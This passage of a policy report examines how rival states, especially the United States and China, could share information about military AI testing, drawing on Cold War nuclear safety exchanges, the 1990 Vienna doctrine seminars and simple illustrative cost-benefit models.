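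A policy document does little to reassure a rival that testing is being done, since a state that skips its trials can publish the same policy as one that runs them. A process description (level 2) is somewhat better because it names who can block a version, which gives the rival something to ask about. Letting the rival's engineers watch a trial (level 6) is the most convincing, though they see only the trial they are invited to. Test results can also reassure the rival if it can confirm that they are real.

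Reassurance can only prevent cuts that fear of the rival would otherwise cause. If Hegseth shrank the test office to save money, evidence about Chinese testing would not have changed his mind. The sender also needs good news to share. A Chinese officer who reads the January memo will probably conclude that the Americans are cutting corners, and an honest briefing might confirm it. Until recently, the Pentagon's test office posted unclassified annual reports on its findings, which rivals could read. By the end of July 2026, they had all disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office.

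Reassurance can also backfire. Proof that the sender tests thoroughly also shows that it will be slow, and some rivals will see a chance to get ahead. Even when *q* falls to zero, a head start is still worth *g*. If *g* is 5 and *A* is 4, a fully reassured army still skips its trials. So reassurance by itself works only on a rival that fears accidents more than it wants to be first. The sender can reduce the temptation by proving that trials took place without revealing when the drone will be ready.

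### Four options from Horowitz and Scharre

Horowitz and Scharre list four things states could do to weaken the incentive to shortcut testing. They offer these as ideas for further study and do not advocate any of them.

Leaders could first say in public that military AI needs strong testing. This is easy to do, and officials who want more tests could cite the statement, especially if it comes with money for test institutions. But states may not do what they say, and a statement that clearly contradicts a state's conduct can damage both the state's credibility and the norm. An American statement would now be harder to believe because of the cuts to the test office.

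States could also publish details of their testing processes without describing what any particular system can do. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other states to conduct them but not releasing its own. States could agree on international standards for testing military AI, building on civilian ones. Nobody could enforce or verify such standards, but like-minded states could unite in supporting them. Civilian scientists from rival states could also work together on AI safety, much as American and Soviet scientists did on the Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975.

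These options fall mostly on levels 1 to 3, and none involves handing over military test data or opening a weapon to inspection. But Horowitz and Scharre warn that the last three could cause leakage by making a rival's weapons more effective. Sharing only high-level information about processes would limit this risk, but it would also do less to improve the rival's testing. A state would have to judge whether an adversary's AI is more dangerous when it works or when it has accidents.

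### The sender's inequality

That judgement can be written as a rough inequality. The sender gains from an exchange when

Δ*p* × *H* > *L* + *E*

Here Δ*p* is the fall in the probability that the rival's system causes an accident, *H* is the harm the sender would suffer from that accident, and *L* and *E* are the expected losses from leakage and exposure. The inequality leaves out sabotage by the partner, which is one of the four risks of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues describe. It also omits what the sender receives in return.

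*H* covers only harm to the sender. If the rival's drone wrongly flags a tractor on its own training range, *H* is close to zero. If it mistakes the sender's supply convoy for a tank column during a border standoff, *H* could include the harm from the first days of a war. A sender that cares about refugees on the rival's side of the border can add harm to them to *H*, but the inequality does not require this.

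The table below shows worked examples for three of the sample items. All the numbers are invented. Costs are in millions of dollars, and each probability is the chance of one serious border accident over five years.

| Item shared | Fall in accident probability | Leakage cost | Exposure cost | Net value if *H* = 10,000 | Net value if *H* = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of who approves each version (level 2) | 0.2 points | 2 | 1 | +17 | +3 |
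| Instructions for winter trials (level 3) | 1 point | 30 | 10 | +60 | −10 |
| Log of missed tanks (level 5) | 2 points | 60 | 120 | +20 | −120 |

If an accident would cost the sender 10,000 (*H*), sharing the instructions has the highest net benefit. It lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which is worth 100, and has costs of 40, leaving 60. Sharing the failure log prevents twice as many accidents, but the costs of exposure cancel most of that benefit. If the sender expects an accident to cost it 3,000, perhaps because its troops are further from the border, only the chart is still worth sharing.

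Changing a different estimate makes the log rank first. Suppose *H* is 10,000 again, but the sender fixes the faults recorded in the log before sharing it, so the harm from exposure drops from 120 to 30. The log is then worth 110, nearly twice as much as the instructions.

Δ*p* is the hardest number to estimate, and it may even be negative if the receiver responds by flying many more missions. It is also tied to *L*, because a more reliable drone is a better scout. With *H* at 10,000 and the original costs, sharing the log breaks even at a fall of 1.8 points, so a sender that guesses 2 will lose by sharing if its guess is more than a tenth too high. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare border accident that precisely. Sharing the chart breaks even at 0.03 points, so the sender would still gain even if it had overestimated the chart's effect by a factor of six.

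## How the United States shared nuclear weapon safety with rivals

Since the early 1960s, the United States has several times had to decide whether to help another nuclear power avoid accidents with its weapons, some of which might be used against American cities. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four of these decisions, using archives and 20 interviews. The decisions are probably the closest precedent for sharing knowledge about military AI safety, because the United States also had to weigh the benefits of a safer rival against the risks of leakage and exposure.

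### Locks and sensors in a nuclear weapon

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. The second requirement covers both safety and security. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) defines safety measures as those that prevent an accidental detonation or a release of plutonium, and security measures as those that stop unauthorised people from reaching or using a weapon.

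A permissive action link is a security device, a coded lock that keeps a weapon's arming circuit disconnected until someone enters the right code. The first models, from the early 1960s, were fairly simple electromechanical combination locks. Later ones disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, and designers put them so deep inside the weapon that a thief would have to take it apart to bypass them.

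Environmental sensing devices are safety features that help prevent a warhead from arming by accident. A missile warhead on its way to a target accelerates for a long time, coasts, and then decelerates sharply as it re-enters the atmosphere. The device measures forces like these and keeps the arming circuit open until it has detected the right ones in the right order. A warhead that falls off a truck or sits in a burning depot doesn't go through that sequence, so it stays unarmed.

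Explaining either idea takes about a minute and reveals almost nothing about any particular weapon. Helping someone build a good lock or sensor reveals much more. The engineers have to discuss where the lock sits in the circuit and what happens if someone cuts a wire, so they soon end up describing the weapon. The sensor's settings also reveal how the missile flies. And an enemy who learned how to trigger a lock's disabling mechanism could perhaps stop the weapon from working.

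### Ding's four cases

Ding argues that what the United States shared depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two countries' specialists had already worked together. A state can explain a simple device in a sentence or a drawing, so it can share one even with a hostile rival. Sharing a complex device requires tacit knowledge, so engineers have to meet repeatedly and may give away something sensitive. Governments take that risk only if their specialists already know and trust each other.

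| Recipient | Technology | Existing cooperation | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Weak | The concept of the early coded locks | Designs of particular weapons |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Weak | Physical protection of nuclear material | Advanced locks |
| Russia, from 1994 | Complex | Strong | Work on seals, containers, monitoring and accident response | Code, performance data and limitations of the monitoring equipment |
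| Pakistan, 2000s | Complex | Weak | About $100 million of basic security aid | Devices integrated into warheads |

American officials passed the concept of the locks to the Soviet Union through several channels in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, when the two countries had hardly any cooperation to build on. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. The disclosure also served to reassure Soviet leaders, who feared that West German crews might get control of the American bombs on their bases. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, but it is hard to say how much the American hints contributed.

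The leaders of the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories set up an exchange in 1995, partly because the American exchange with Russia was going well. It began with workshops in the United States. According to Brandt and Hecker's *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023), the first substantial joint project demonstrated ways to protect and track nuclear material. The demonstration took place at a civilian site in China, away from any warheads, and the exchange never covered advanced locks. In 1999, a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox alleged that China was using the exchange to spy. Independent nuclear experts disputed this, but the Chinese laboratories suspended direct contact with the American ones.

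Civilian cooperation continued on a smaller scale. The two countries worked together on radiological security for the 2008 Beijing Olympics and later opened a nuclear security centre outside the city. Strategic competition has since derailed official contact on nuclear security too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit that helped run a Track 2 dialogue at the centre in July 2026.

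Pakistan was more an American partner than a rival, so it fits the comparison less well. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid for training and for equipment such as night-vision goggles and radiation detectors, but supplied nothing that went inside a warhead. The Pakistanis were also wary, because they suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch". Bucknall and colleagues describe the same kind of backdoor risk, which in this case worried the recipient.

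### How the exchange with Russia began

The United States shared most with Russia, under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) presents memories that Siegfried Hecker collected from 22 people, half of them Russian, between 2012 and 2015. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when the contacts began. Most of the people he asked had worked on the exchange and were proud of it, so their accounts may play down the worries of officials who opposed it.

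By 1992, the Soviet collapse had left nuclear warheads in several new states, and Russia had to bring them back and dismantle many of them. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) provided for cooperation on destroying weapons and on moving and storing them securely in the meantime. Early work included a container for the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads. The two countries' laboratories already had some experience of working with each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured nuclear explosions at the other's test sites.

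In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a side conversation about taking warheads apart. Rady Ilkaev, from the weapons institute at Sarov, said the two countries would have to manage any cooperation on this carefully. Paul White of Los Alamos, who took part, thought both governments needed to be involved.

The American laboratories started work before there was a formal agreement. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, set aside $1 million from its weapons programme, and the State Department allowed joint seminars on related subjects such as hazardous materials. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in all. Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapons analyst, recalled that the seminars showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

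After that, the formal negotiations took only three short rounds. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, signed the agreement on 16 December 1994.

Russian specialists had their own reasons for wanting the exchange. After the Chernobyl disaster, Ilkaev said, most of them believed that weapon safety should depend less on people and more on technology, and the Americans were ahead in that technology. Olga Vorontsova, also from Sarov, mentioned the risk of accidents while warheads were being moved and the threat of a terrorist insider, which had been unthinkable in the Soviet Union.

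### Seals, solvents and negative guidance

A joint committee oversaw the exchange, and three working groups carried it out, each with an American and a Russian chair. One dealt with dismantling warheads, another with protecting them in storage and transport, and a third with accident response and sensitive information. Progress was easier for the storage and transport group because its subject was the least sensitive, according to its Russian chair, German Smirnov. The dismantlement group held only one workshop on dismantlement safety, in June 2000, five and a half years after the signing.

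According to Vorontsova, the Russians sorted information into what they could not exchange under any conditions, what they could give only to American specialists, and what they could publish anywhere. Most of the exchange concerned the second category, and Vorontsova counted the procedures for handling it among the programme's achievements.

Tamper-indicating devices were among the easier safety technologies to publish. A seal shows that someone has opened a container, though it may not keep an intruder out. Afanasiev's *On International Cooperation in Nuclear Weapons Safety* lists the types that the Sarov institute developed, including padlock seals, a version with a radio tag, and heavier seals that also worked as locks. The institute protected them with 12 Russian patents, which made the designs public. Engineers could be this open because a seal works the same way whatever is in the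 container.

American specialists did share some practical knowledge about the warheads themselves. In 2000, specialists from Livermore, the third American weapons laboratory, told their Russian counterparts that they used the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide to remove high explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts. The Russian specialists said that the United States "has given us a gift". The information gave Russian technicians a safer way to take warheads apart without making the remaining ones more powerful.

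For questions closer to secret designs, Ding describes a technique called negative guidance. The receiver's engineers explain what they plan to do, and the sender's engineers tell them which approaches will fail without describing their own. American officials used the same method in the 1970s to help France with its nuclear weapons. Each answer reveals little, but ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one option out of 1,024. A "no" can also suggest that the sender tried the approach and ran into trouble.

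### Testing each other's warhead monitors

The most hands-on project was called TOBOS, from the Russian for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems". It grew out of AMIS, a Russian system for monitoring a warhead inside its container. Sandia and the Moscow weapons institute VNIIA first tried AMIS in a mock storage site that opened in the city in December 1999. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by the engineers Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the procedure. A truck delivers a container, and a crane unloads it. In the next room, staff check the cargo, attach a monitoring device and enter the container in the inventory. They then place it in the vault, where the device regularly reports its status to a control room on site and to the institute's main laboratory, 15 kilometres away.

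The mock site reproduced the typical routine of a Russian weapons depot in unclassified form, so American visitors could watch the whole process without entering a real depot. Sandia was also working on warhead monitoring, and Sandia Lab News traces the lab's later work to a 1990s programme that developed monitoring concepts for a single type of weapon. Sandia sent the Russians a system called T-1, and VNIIA sent Sandia a copy of AMIS. According to Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA, this cross-testing showed that both systems worked and did much the same job.

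Under TOBOS, the partners then tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, road vehicles and trains at a Russian defence ministry research centre in St Petersburg. Sviridov thought this was the only project in the exchange in which the two countries' military agencies actively took part alongside the weapons laboratories. The Russian defence ministry later began introducing some of the technology at its own facilities.

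Ding found that the teams visited sites and tested components, but both sides still withheld software code, performance data and known limitations. In terms of the six levels, they offered hands-on access (level 6) but refused to share code (level 4) and data (level 5). Rivals don't have to work up the levels in order, and skipping these two limited what each side exposed. An engineer who sees an alarm go off in ten trials out of ten learns that it generally works, but doesn't get a list of the conditions in which it fails, which would be much more useful to a thief.

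The restrictions also limited what the visitors could conclude. Ten successes in ten independent trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%. To draw a stronger conclusion, the receiver would have to run many more trials or trust the sender's records.

### Why the exchange ended

Hecker says the agreement expired in 2005, while Ding says the exchange ended in 2007. The exchange ended gradually. Voznyuk remembered politicians telling Russian specialists in 2003 not to sign new contracts. Jose Saloio of Sandia said his laboratory had no new projects by 2006 and finished the old ones by 2009.

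Several American participants blame a loss of focus. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added a deliberately vague line about cooperation on dismantling warheads. The laboratories used it to study how one country could prove to the other that it had taken a warhead apart. This brought in more money, more laboratories and the aims of arms control, and moved the work from the outside of the container towards the warhead inside. Voznyuk said that specialists found it hard to stay at a conceptual level on such subjects, and that the authorities refused a proposal to model dismantlement on computers. White recalled that the governments never put the laboratories' dismantlement techniques into practice.

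Legal terms were another obstacle. In 2006, according to Vorontsova, the Americans proposed additional documents on liability and intellectual property. While the talks dragged on, the laboratories had no legal basis for new contracts. Russian security officials had also become stricter. Roger Hagengruber of Sandia thought Americans had encouraged this through "nuclear tourism", broken commitments and companies that used the contacts for profit.

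Vorontsova also thought the programme had by then exhausted its original aims. The participants disagree about which of these causes mattered most, and worsening political relations made all of them harder to fix. Little nuclear cooperation between the two countries has survived. In October 2025, Russia formally withdrew from an agreement on disposing of weapons-grade plutonium (Aris, 2025, *Russia withdraws from Cold War plutonium disposal pact with US*).

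### Other explanations for the pattern

Ding's theory fits all four cases, but other explanations fit some of them too. One is Russia's weakness after 1991. Washington may have shared more because Russia no longer seemed much of a threat, and Russian institutes needed the money. Yuri Barmakov, who ran VNIIA, admitted that "curiosity and materialistic interest" drove his institute at first, when even modest contracts were a great help. Voznyuk insisted that economics was not the main reason. Weakness probably explains why Russia opened up so quickly, but not why the Americans gave Pakistan, which was much weaker, only basic aid.

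The law better explains the case of Pakistan. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power, so American lawyers could see a lock designed for a Pakistani warhead as a breach. This argument doesn't apply to China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear power and which joined it in 1992. Secrecy and export laws also applied to Russia. The Russians believed that O'Leary had promised them fast computers, but US rules prohibited the transfer and they never got them. But when both governments wanted an exchange badly enough, they negotiated an agreement that allowed it.

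Domestic politics is the strongest alternative explanation for the Chinese case. The programme with China had run for only four years when the Cox report appeared, and the Russian exchange had not yet held its dismantlement workshop four years after its own agreement. China might have received more if Congress had left the programme alone. If so, the thin basis of cooperation did not stop the transfer. Ding could reply that a stronger relationship would have survived the accusations, and one Chinese case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

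It is also hard to say how much cooperation counts as an existing basis. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that a Chinese scientific delegation visited Los Alamos in 1978, ten years before the Joint Verification Experiment. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, later toured the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. He brought home rock samples for American colleagues who wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion, so even a friendly visit revealed some information about the site. Measured by years of contact, China had the longer history. Ding's coding makes sense only if contact on weapon safety counts for more than contact on general physics.

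The participants in Hecker's roundtable describe the United States working with Russia on containers, seals, monitoring systems and accident response. None describes it giving Russia a permissive action link or a sensor for use inside a warhead. So Russia got more help and more joint work than China, but on this evidence neither got the integrated devices that the theory is mainly about. The comparison is fairly good evidence that trust lets rivals work together more closely on equipment around a weapon, but weaker evidence about whether trust would ever lead them to share devices that go inside it.

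Of the two variables, complexity seems to explain the cases better. The Soviet case shows that governments can pass on a simple idea during a crisis, and the Russian participants found external equipment easier to discuss than warheads. Existing cooperation clearly helped too. In *The Human Dimension*, Kassianova and Hecker (2023) consider personal relationships and trust integral to the laboratories' work, and the quick negotiations of 1994 support this view. But the specialists knew each other better in 2005 than in 1994, and the exchange still ended because trust between engineers could not replace their governments' backing.

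### What carries over to AI

The Russian exchange worked best on equipment that treated the warhead as a sealed box. Some AI safeguards could do the same with a model. A device on the drone could record who loaded which version of the recognition model, and raise an alarm if it differed from the version the testers approved. Rival engineers could try to fool the device without seeing the model, much as Sandia and VNIIA tested each other's monitors. This would help with unauthorised use and untested updates, but it would not show whether the approved version recognises tanks in snow, because that depends on the model itself.

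The balance of risks and benefits also favoured sharing more for nuclear weapons than for the drone. Making a warhead less likely to explode in a depot does not make it more powerful, so leakage was a small concern for most of the items shared. Reducing a reconnaissance drone's false alarms, however, makes it a better scout. A nuclear accident would also do far more harm. Arkady Brish, a veteran Russian weapons designer, said that an accidental megaton explosion would mean the end of an entire region. A sender can accept considerable exposure to make such an accident less likely, but it should accept much less to prevent a reconnaissance drone's errors, unless those errors could start a war.

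Negative guidance would transfer fairly easily to military AI. If a rival outlined its plan for winter drone trials, the sender's testers could reply that the plan would miss an important fault, without naming the fault or sharing a test method. The reply would suggest that the sender's own drone had once had the same fault, so the sender should fix its drone before replying. Both sides would also need to limit the number of questions, for the same reason as with warhead designs.

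The slow build-up of trust would transfer less well to military AI. Seven and a half years passed between the Russians' first request to talk about dismantling warheads and the workshop on how to do it safely. Nuclear warheads change so slowly that the subject was still relevant by then. In the same time, an army might retrain the model in a drone dozens of times and replace the drone itself. An exchange that slow would have to cover things that last longer than a model, such as how testers choose conditions or who can block a release.

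Nuclear specialists were also a small group who worked for a few state institutions, whereas commercial companies build many of the AI systems that armed forces use. These companies have trade secrets to protect from each other as well as from foreign governments, so the intellectual property questions that troubled the Russian exchange in its last years would probably come up at the first meeting. A Stanford University programme with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 partly avoided this problem. According to Brandt and Hecker, its planners focused on defining threats and what security systems should be able to do, assuming that China could build whatever equipment it needed.

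The motives from the 1990s would be the hardest part to reproduce. Neither the United States nor China needs the other's money to keep its laboratories open, so both would have to get something else out of an exchange. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, recalled telling an American official that both sides had to benefit, and thought there would be suspicion if only one did. The Russian specialists had also seen Chernobyl, which Ilkaev and Brish both mentioned when looking back on the early cooperation. No military AI accident has yet persuaded engineers on both sides in the same way.

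## Principles, policy documents and doctrine briefings

Level 1 consists of broad statements of principle, rules such as those on who may approve a weapon, and the doctrine that guides commanders in using a system. Approval rules often stay in force for years, so even a slow exchange between rivals could keep up with changes to them. The United States and China already publish some Level 1 material, but different parts of it.

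### What the American and Chinese texts reveal

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as those that defend a base by shooting down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings fundamentally alter its risks.

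A Chinese officer who reads the directive learns which offices decide, at what points, and how a project can bypass them, but not what evidence the three officials ask for, how many weapons they have rejected or how often anyone has used the waiver. The central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not specify which levels are appropriate. American diplomats have defended this vagueness by arguing that the right level varies from weapon to weapon. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover a reconnaissance drone that marks tanks on a screen, even if artillery then fires at whatever the drone has marked.

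China submitted its position paper on military AI to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021. The paper urges all countries, and major powers especially, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It says that weapons should stay under human control, that people should be able to suspend them at any time, and that armed forces should avoid immature technology that could do serious harm. These recommendations are addressed to countries in general, and the paper does not name a Chinese office that approves weapons or describe a test that weapons must pass.

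Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, considers the Chinese approach more explicitly regulatory than the American one. That is a fair description of what China wants from international rules. But the American directive is far more useful to a rival trying to learn how a weapon gets approved, because it is an order to the Pentagon's own staff. Swapping the two published texts would achieve very little, because China already has the directive and the United States would still know almost nothing about procedures in the People's Liberation Army.

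The two governments also use the same words differently. In a 2018 paper for UN talks in Geneva, China listed the features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. An armed drone that chooses its own targets but obeys a recall signal is autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. A Chinese promise never to field autonomous weapons could therefore exclude most of the systems that worry the Pentagon.

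### The declaration that neither power signed

In February 2026, the United States and China opted out of a declaration encouraging more openness about military AI. Delegates from 85 countries produced the non-binding declaration at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Its 20 principles cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and robust testing (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). It also encourages states to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". This is a commitment to exchange level 1 material, but the exception is wide enough to let any government decline.

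Thirty-five countries initially signed the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of signatories later grew to 45. The list does not include the United States or China. Both endorsed the first REAIM summit's text in 2023, and the United States endorsed the second in 2024 but China did not, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

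Neither government appears to have given an official reason for staying out. In its account of the summit, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the Chinese foreign ministry supports human control of weapons, a role for the UN and transparency about policy, but does not mention the decision. The fullest explanation comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper. Jin thinks China found the phrase "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in the lead of the countries that moved first. In Jin's view, the United States wanted to keep its freedom to deploy quickly and did not want to write rules with countries like China.

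The point about speed fits Hegseth's January memo well, although a Chinese party newspaper is not the best source on American motives. Jin also mentions two obstacles that both countries face: rules about secret systems are very hard to verify, and the declaration was too general to deal with concrete risks such as battlefield misjudgement. Delegates gave Waldersee another explanation for the low number of signatures, saying that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of joint agreements.

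Even if both states had signed it, the declaration would have given rivals little chance to question each other. An expert commission had recommended a permanent dialogue mechanism, but RSIS notes that the final text left it out. Briefings between two countries could fill that gap and would also avoid the dispute over the UN's role. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Camp and Bachman of Sandia list that dispute among the obstacles to cooperation. They propose an official bilateral dialogue on military uses of AI.

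### Three weeks in Vienna

The main precedent for such briefings is a series of seminars on military doctrine held in Vienna. The first ran from 16 January to 5 February 1990, about two months after the fall of the Berlin Wall. All 35 states of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) sent representatives, a British defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Military Doctrines Seminar*). They included NATO and Warsaw Pact members and neutral countries. President George H. W. Bush asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to give the first American presentation (White House, 1990). The Soviet chief of the general staff also attended.

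The delegates discussed how their forces were organised, what they trained for and how they planned their budgets. *Vojenská strategie* (Sládeček and Štěpánek, 1992) includes extracts from several of the Western speeches. Powell presented four principles of American defence policy and six that governed the American role in NATO. Britain's General Richard Vincent said that the Warsaw Pact still had far more forces than it needed for defence. West Germany's Admiral Dieter Wellershoff called the Pact's ability to launch a surprise attack the central problem of his country's security.

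One disagreement at the seminar shows what a doctrine briefing can add when both sides already know the plan. NATO planned to strike the second and later waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front. Powell said this was necessary because NATO was too weak to hold off wave after wave of fresh tanks. Nelson's *Confidence and Security-Building Measures in Eastern Europe* reports that Warsaw Pact delegates, above all the Poles, objected throughout the seminar that the plan was really offensive. The Poles heard the reasoning behind the plan from the most senior American officer, and the Americans learned how it looked to the people it was aimed at.

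The seminar's rules encouraged this kind of argument. Under its mandate, delegates were to hold a free and open exchange without proposing substantial new measures, according to *CSBMs in the New Europe*, a history of European confidence-building by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The officers could therefore explain and ask questions without having to negotiate. At a later seminar, panellists were to give short introductions and then join a discussion with the other participants, according to the agenda published by the OSCE, the CSCE's successor.

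Questions about budgets soon became more formal. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), which the same states adopted that November, required each government to send the others its military budget every year. The others had two months to submit questions, and the government had to make every effort to answer "fully and promptly".

### What changed after the seminars

SIPRI credits the 1990 seminar with two practical results, the exchange of budget information and an agreement to meet every year to review how states were carrying out their commitments. Eastern delegates rejected counterattack strategies and showed interest in purely defensive postures, although it was too early for some of their countries to have really changed their doctrines. Nelson adds that Hungary and Czechoslovakia joined the neutral states in asking for regular seminars.

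A presentation that reveals no secrets can still inform a rival's officers if their own government has misled them. Sládeček and Štěpánek, two Czechoslovak reserve colonels, wrote that official accounts of Western strategy had been deliberately distorted until recently, and they used the seminar as a main source for correcting them.

It is much harder to show that the seminars made anyone safer. According to White House (1990) notes, the Soviet chief of staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, told Bush that he and Powell had signed a plan in October 1990 for exchanges between their armed forces. But communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe at the time, and the two generals might well have signed the plan even if they had never met in Vienna. The seminars probably benefited from improving East-West relations more than they caused the improvement.

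Later seminars were shorter. The second, in October 1991, lasted 11 days. Delegates agreed that offensive doctrines were no longer desirable but could not settle what counted as defensive, and they used such different terms that someone proposed a comparative glossary. The Soviet Union had also wanted a seminar on naval doctrine, which the United States refused. The third, in January 1998, lasted three days and drew about 350 representatives of 54 states, according to the OSCE's *Seminar on defence policies and military doctrines concludes in Vienna* (1998). A fourth followed in 2001. By 2011, the seminars lasted two days (OSCE, 2011). Russia took part in the OSCE for decades and still invaded Ukraine, so doctrine seminars cannot restrain a government that has decided to attack.

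### The 2014 US–China memorandum

The United States and China have a more limited version of the same idea. In November 2014, during President Barack Obama's visit to Beijing, they announced a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. One annex covers major developments in security policy and strategy, and another covers the observation of exercises. A year later, the two defence ministries added an annex on using their telephone link in a crisis. Notification is voluntary, so each side decides whether a change is important enough to mention.

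There is little public evidence of how the policy annex has been used. Neither ministry seems to have published a full list of its notifications, and the obvious things to notify, such as a new defence white paper, soon become public anyway. Meetings where officials could discuss such documents have depended on politics. China cancelled the annual defence policy talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in January 2024. That September, China told the United States in advance that it would test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. The Pentagon welcomed the warning, but it is unclear whether either side considered it a notification under the memorandum.

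The annex is attractive for AI mainly because it already exists. If both sides still honour it, the Pentagon could use it to notify China of a new version of Directive 3000.09, and China could do the same with any rules of its own. But the rival would learn only that a policy had changed, and would still need a way to ask what the change means for a particular kind of weapon.

### What an AI briefing could cover

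A reciprocal briefing could start with four subjects. An army with working procedures should be able to answer the questions in the table without describing any particular system.

| Subject | What each side would explain | A useful follow-up question | What it could keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval authority | Which offices must agree before development and fielding, and who can waive this | After the last waiver, did the system ever go through the full review? | The name of the system |
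| Human judgement | What an operator must see and decide before a strike | What may the weapon do if it loses contact with the operator? | How much jamming breaks the link |
| Power to halt fielding | Who can stop a new version, and who can overrule them | Has anyone stopped one in the past two years? | The fault that they found |
| Triggers for a retest | Which changes to the model, targets or surroundings require new trials | Does retraining on 500 new images count? | The conditions that remain untested |

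The last two subjects border on level 2, but a policy document can cover each in a paragraph. Leakage would be close to zero, because knowing who signs a form does not help a rival's drones find tanks. Exposure would come mostly from the details in the last column, some of which briefers may accidentally reveal under friendly questioning.

The experience in Vienna suggests some practical rules. The two sides could first agree on a glossary, so that "autonomous" and "human control" mean the same thing to both. Each could send its text a month before the briefing and bring officers who apply the rules as well as diplomats. They could submit written questions within two months, as with the European budgets. The next year's briefing could begin with whatever had changed since.

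### The cheap talk objection

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Policy statements on AI are close to cheap talk. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) include regular doctrine exchanges among the measures that help states tell offensive from defensive behaviour. But they warn that lying is easier when a technology reveals little about its owner's plans, and that without empirical tests states could bluff about their AI.

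During the Cold War, the Soviet side's declaration that it would not use nuclear weapons first meant little. Colonels Sládeček and Štěpánek describe a staff exercise in Prague in 1961, at which the Soviet general Aleksei Antonov asked officers what they would do if two sources confirmed that a nuclear attack was 20 minutes away. One officer decided to strike first. Antonov told him that this made him the aggressor, because it broke their side's declared policy. Yet according to the colonels, Soviet strategy came to depend on such a pre-emptive strike, and the Warsaw Pact's exercises rehearsed almost nothing but attacks.

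A government can publish a rule that lets a test team block a new version of a drone, even if its army ignores the rule. Face-to-face questioning makes this kind of deception harder. An officer who is asked when a team last blocked a version would have to invent a case, and the story would have to match what a colleague says when asked the same question. However, the government can coach its officers, forbid them to answer or send people who sincerely believe the official version.

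The model of two armies from earlier can show how much this might matter. Suppose an army thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival skips tests, which is above the 50% at which it would skip its own. A published policy leaves the figure at 60%. Now suppose that a rival that tests gives a coherent briefing 95% of the time, and a rival that skips tests manages it 60% of the time. After a coherent briefing, the chance that the rival is skipping falls to

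(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

This is just enough for the army to run its trials. But if coaching lets a rival that skips tests pass 90% of the time, the figure falls only to 59%, and the briefing doesn't change the army's decision. Also, with the original numbers, an incoherent briefing raises the figure to 92%, so an army that tests properly but sends badly prepared officers may do itself real harm. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how well officers bluff about AI testing.

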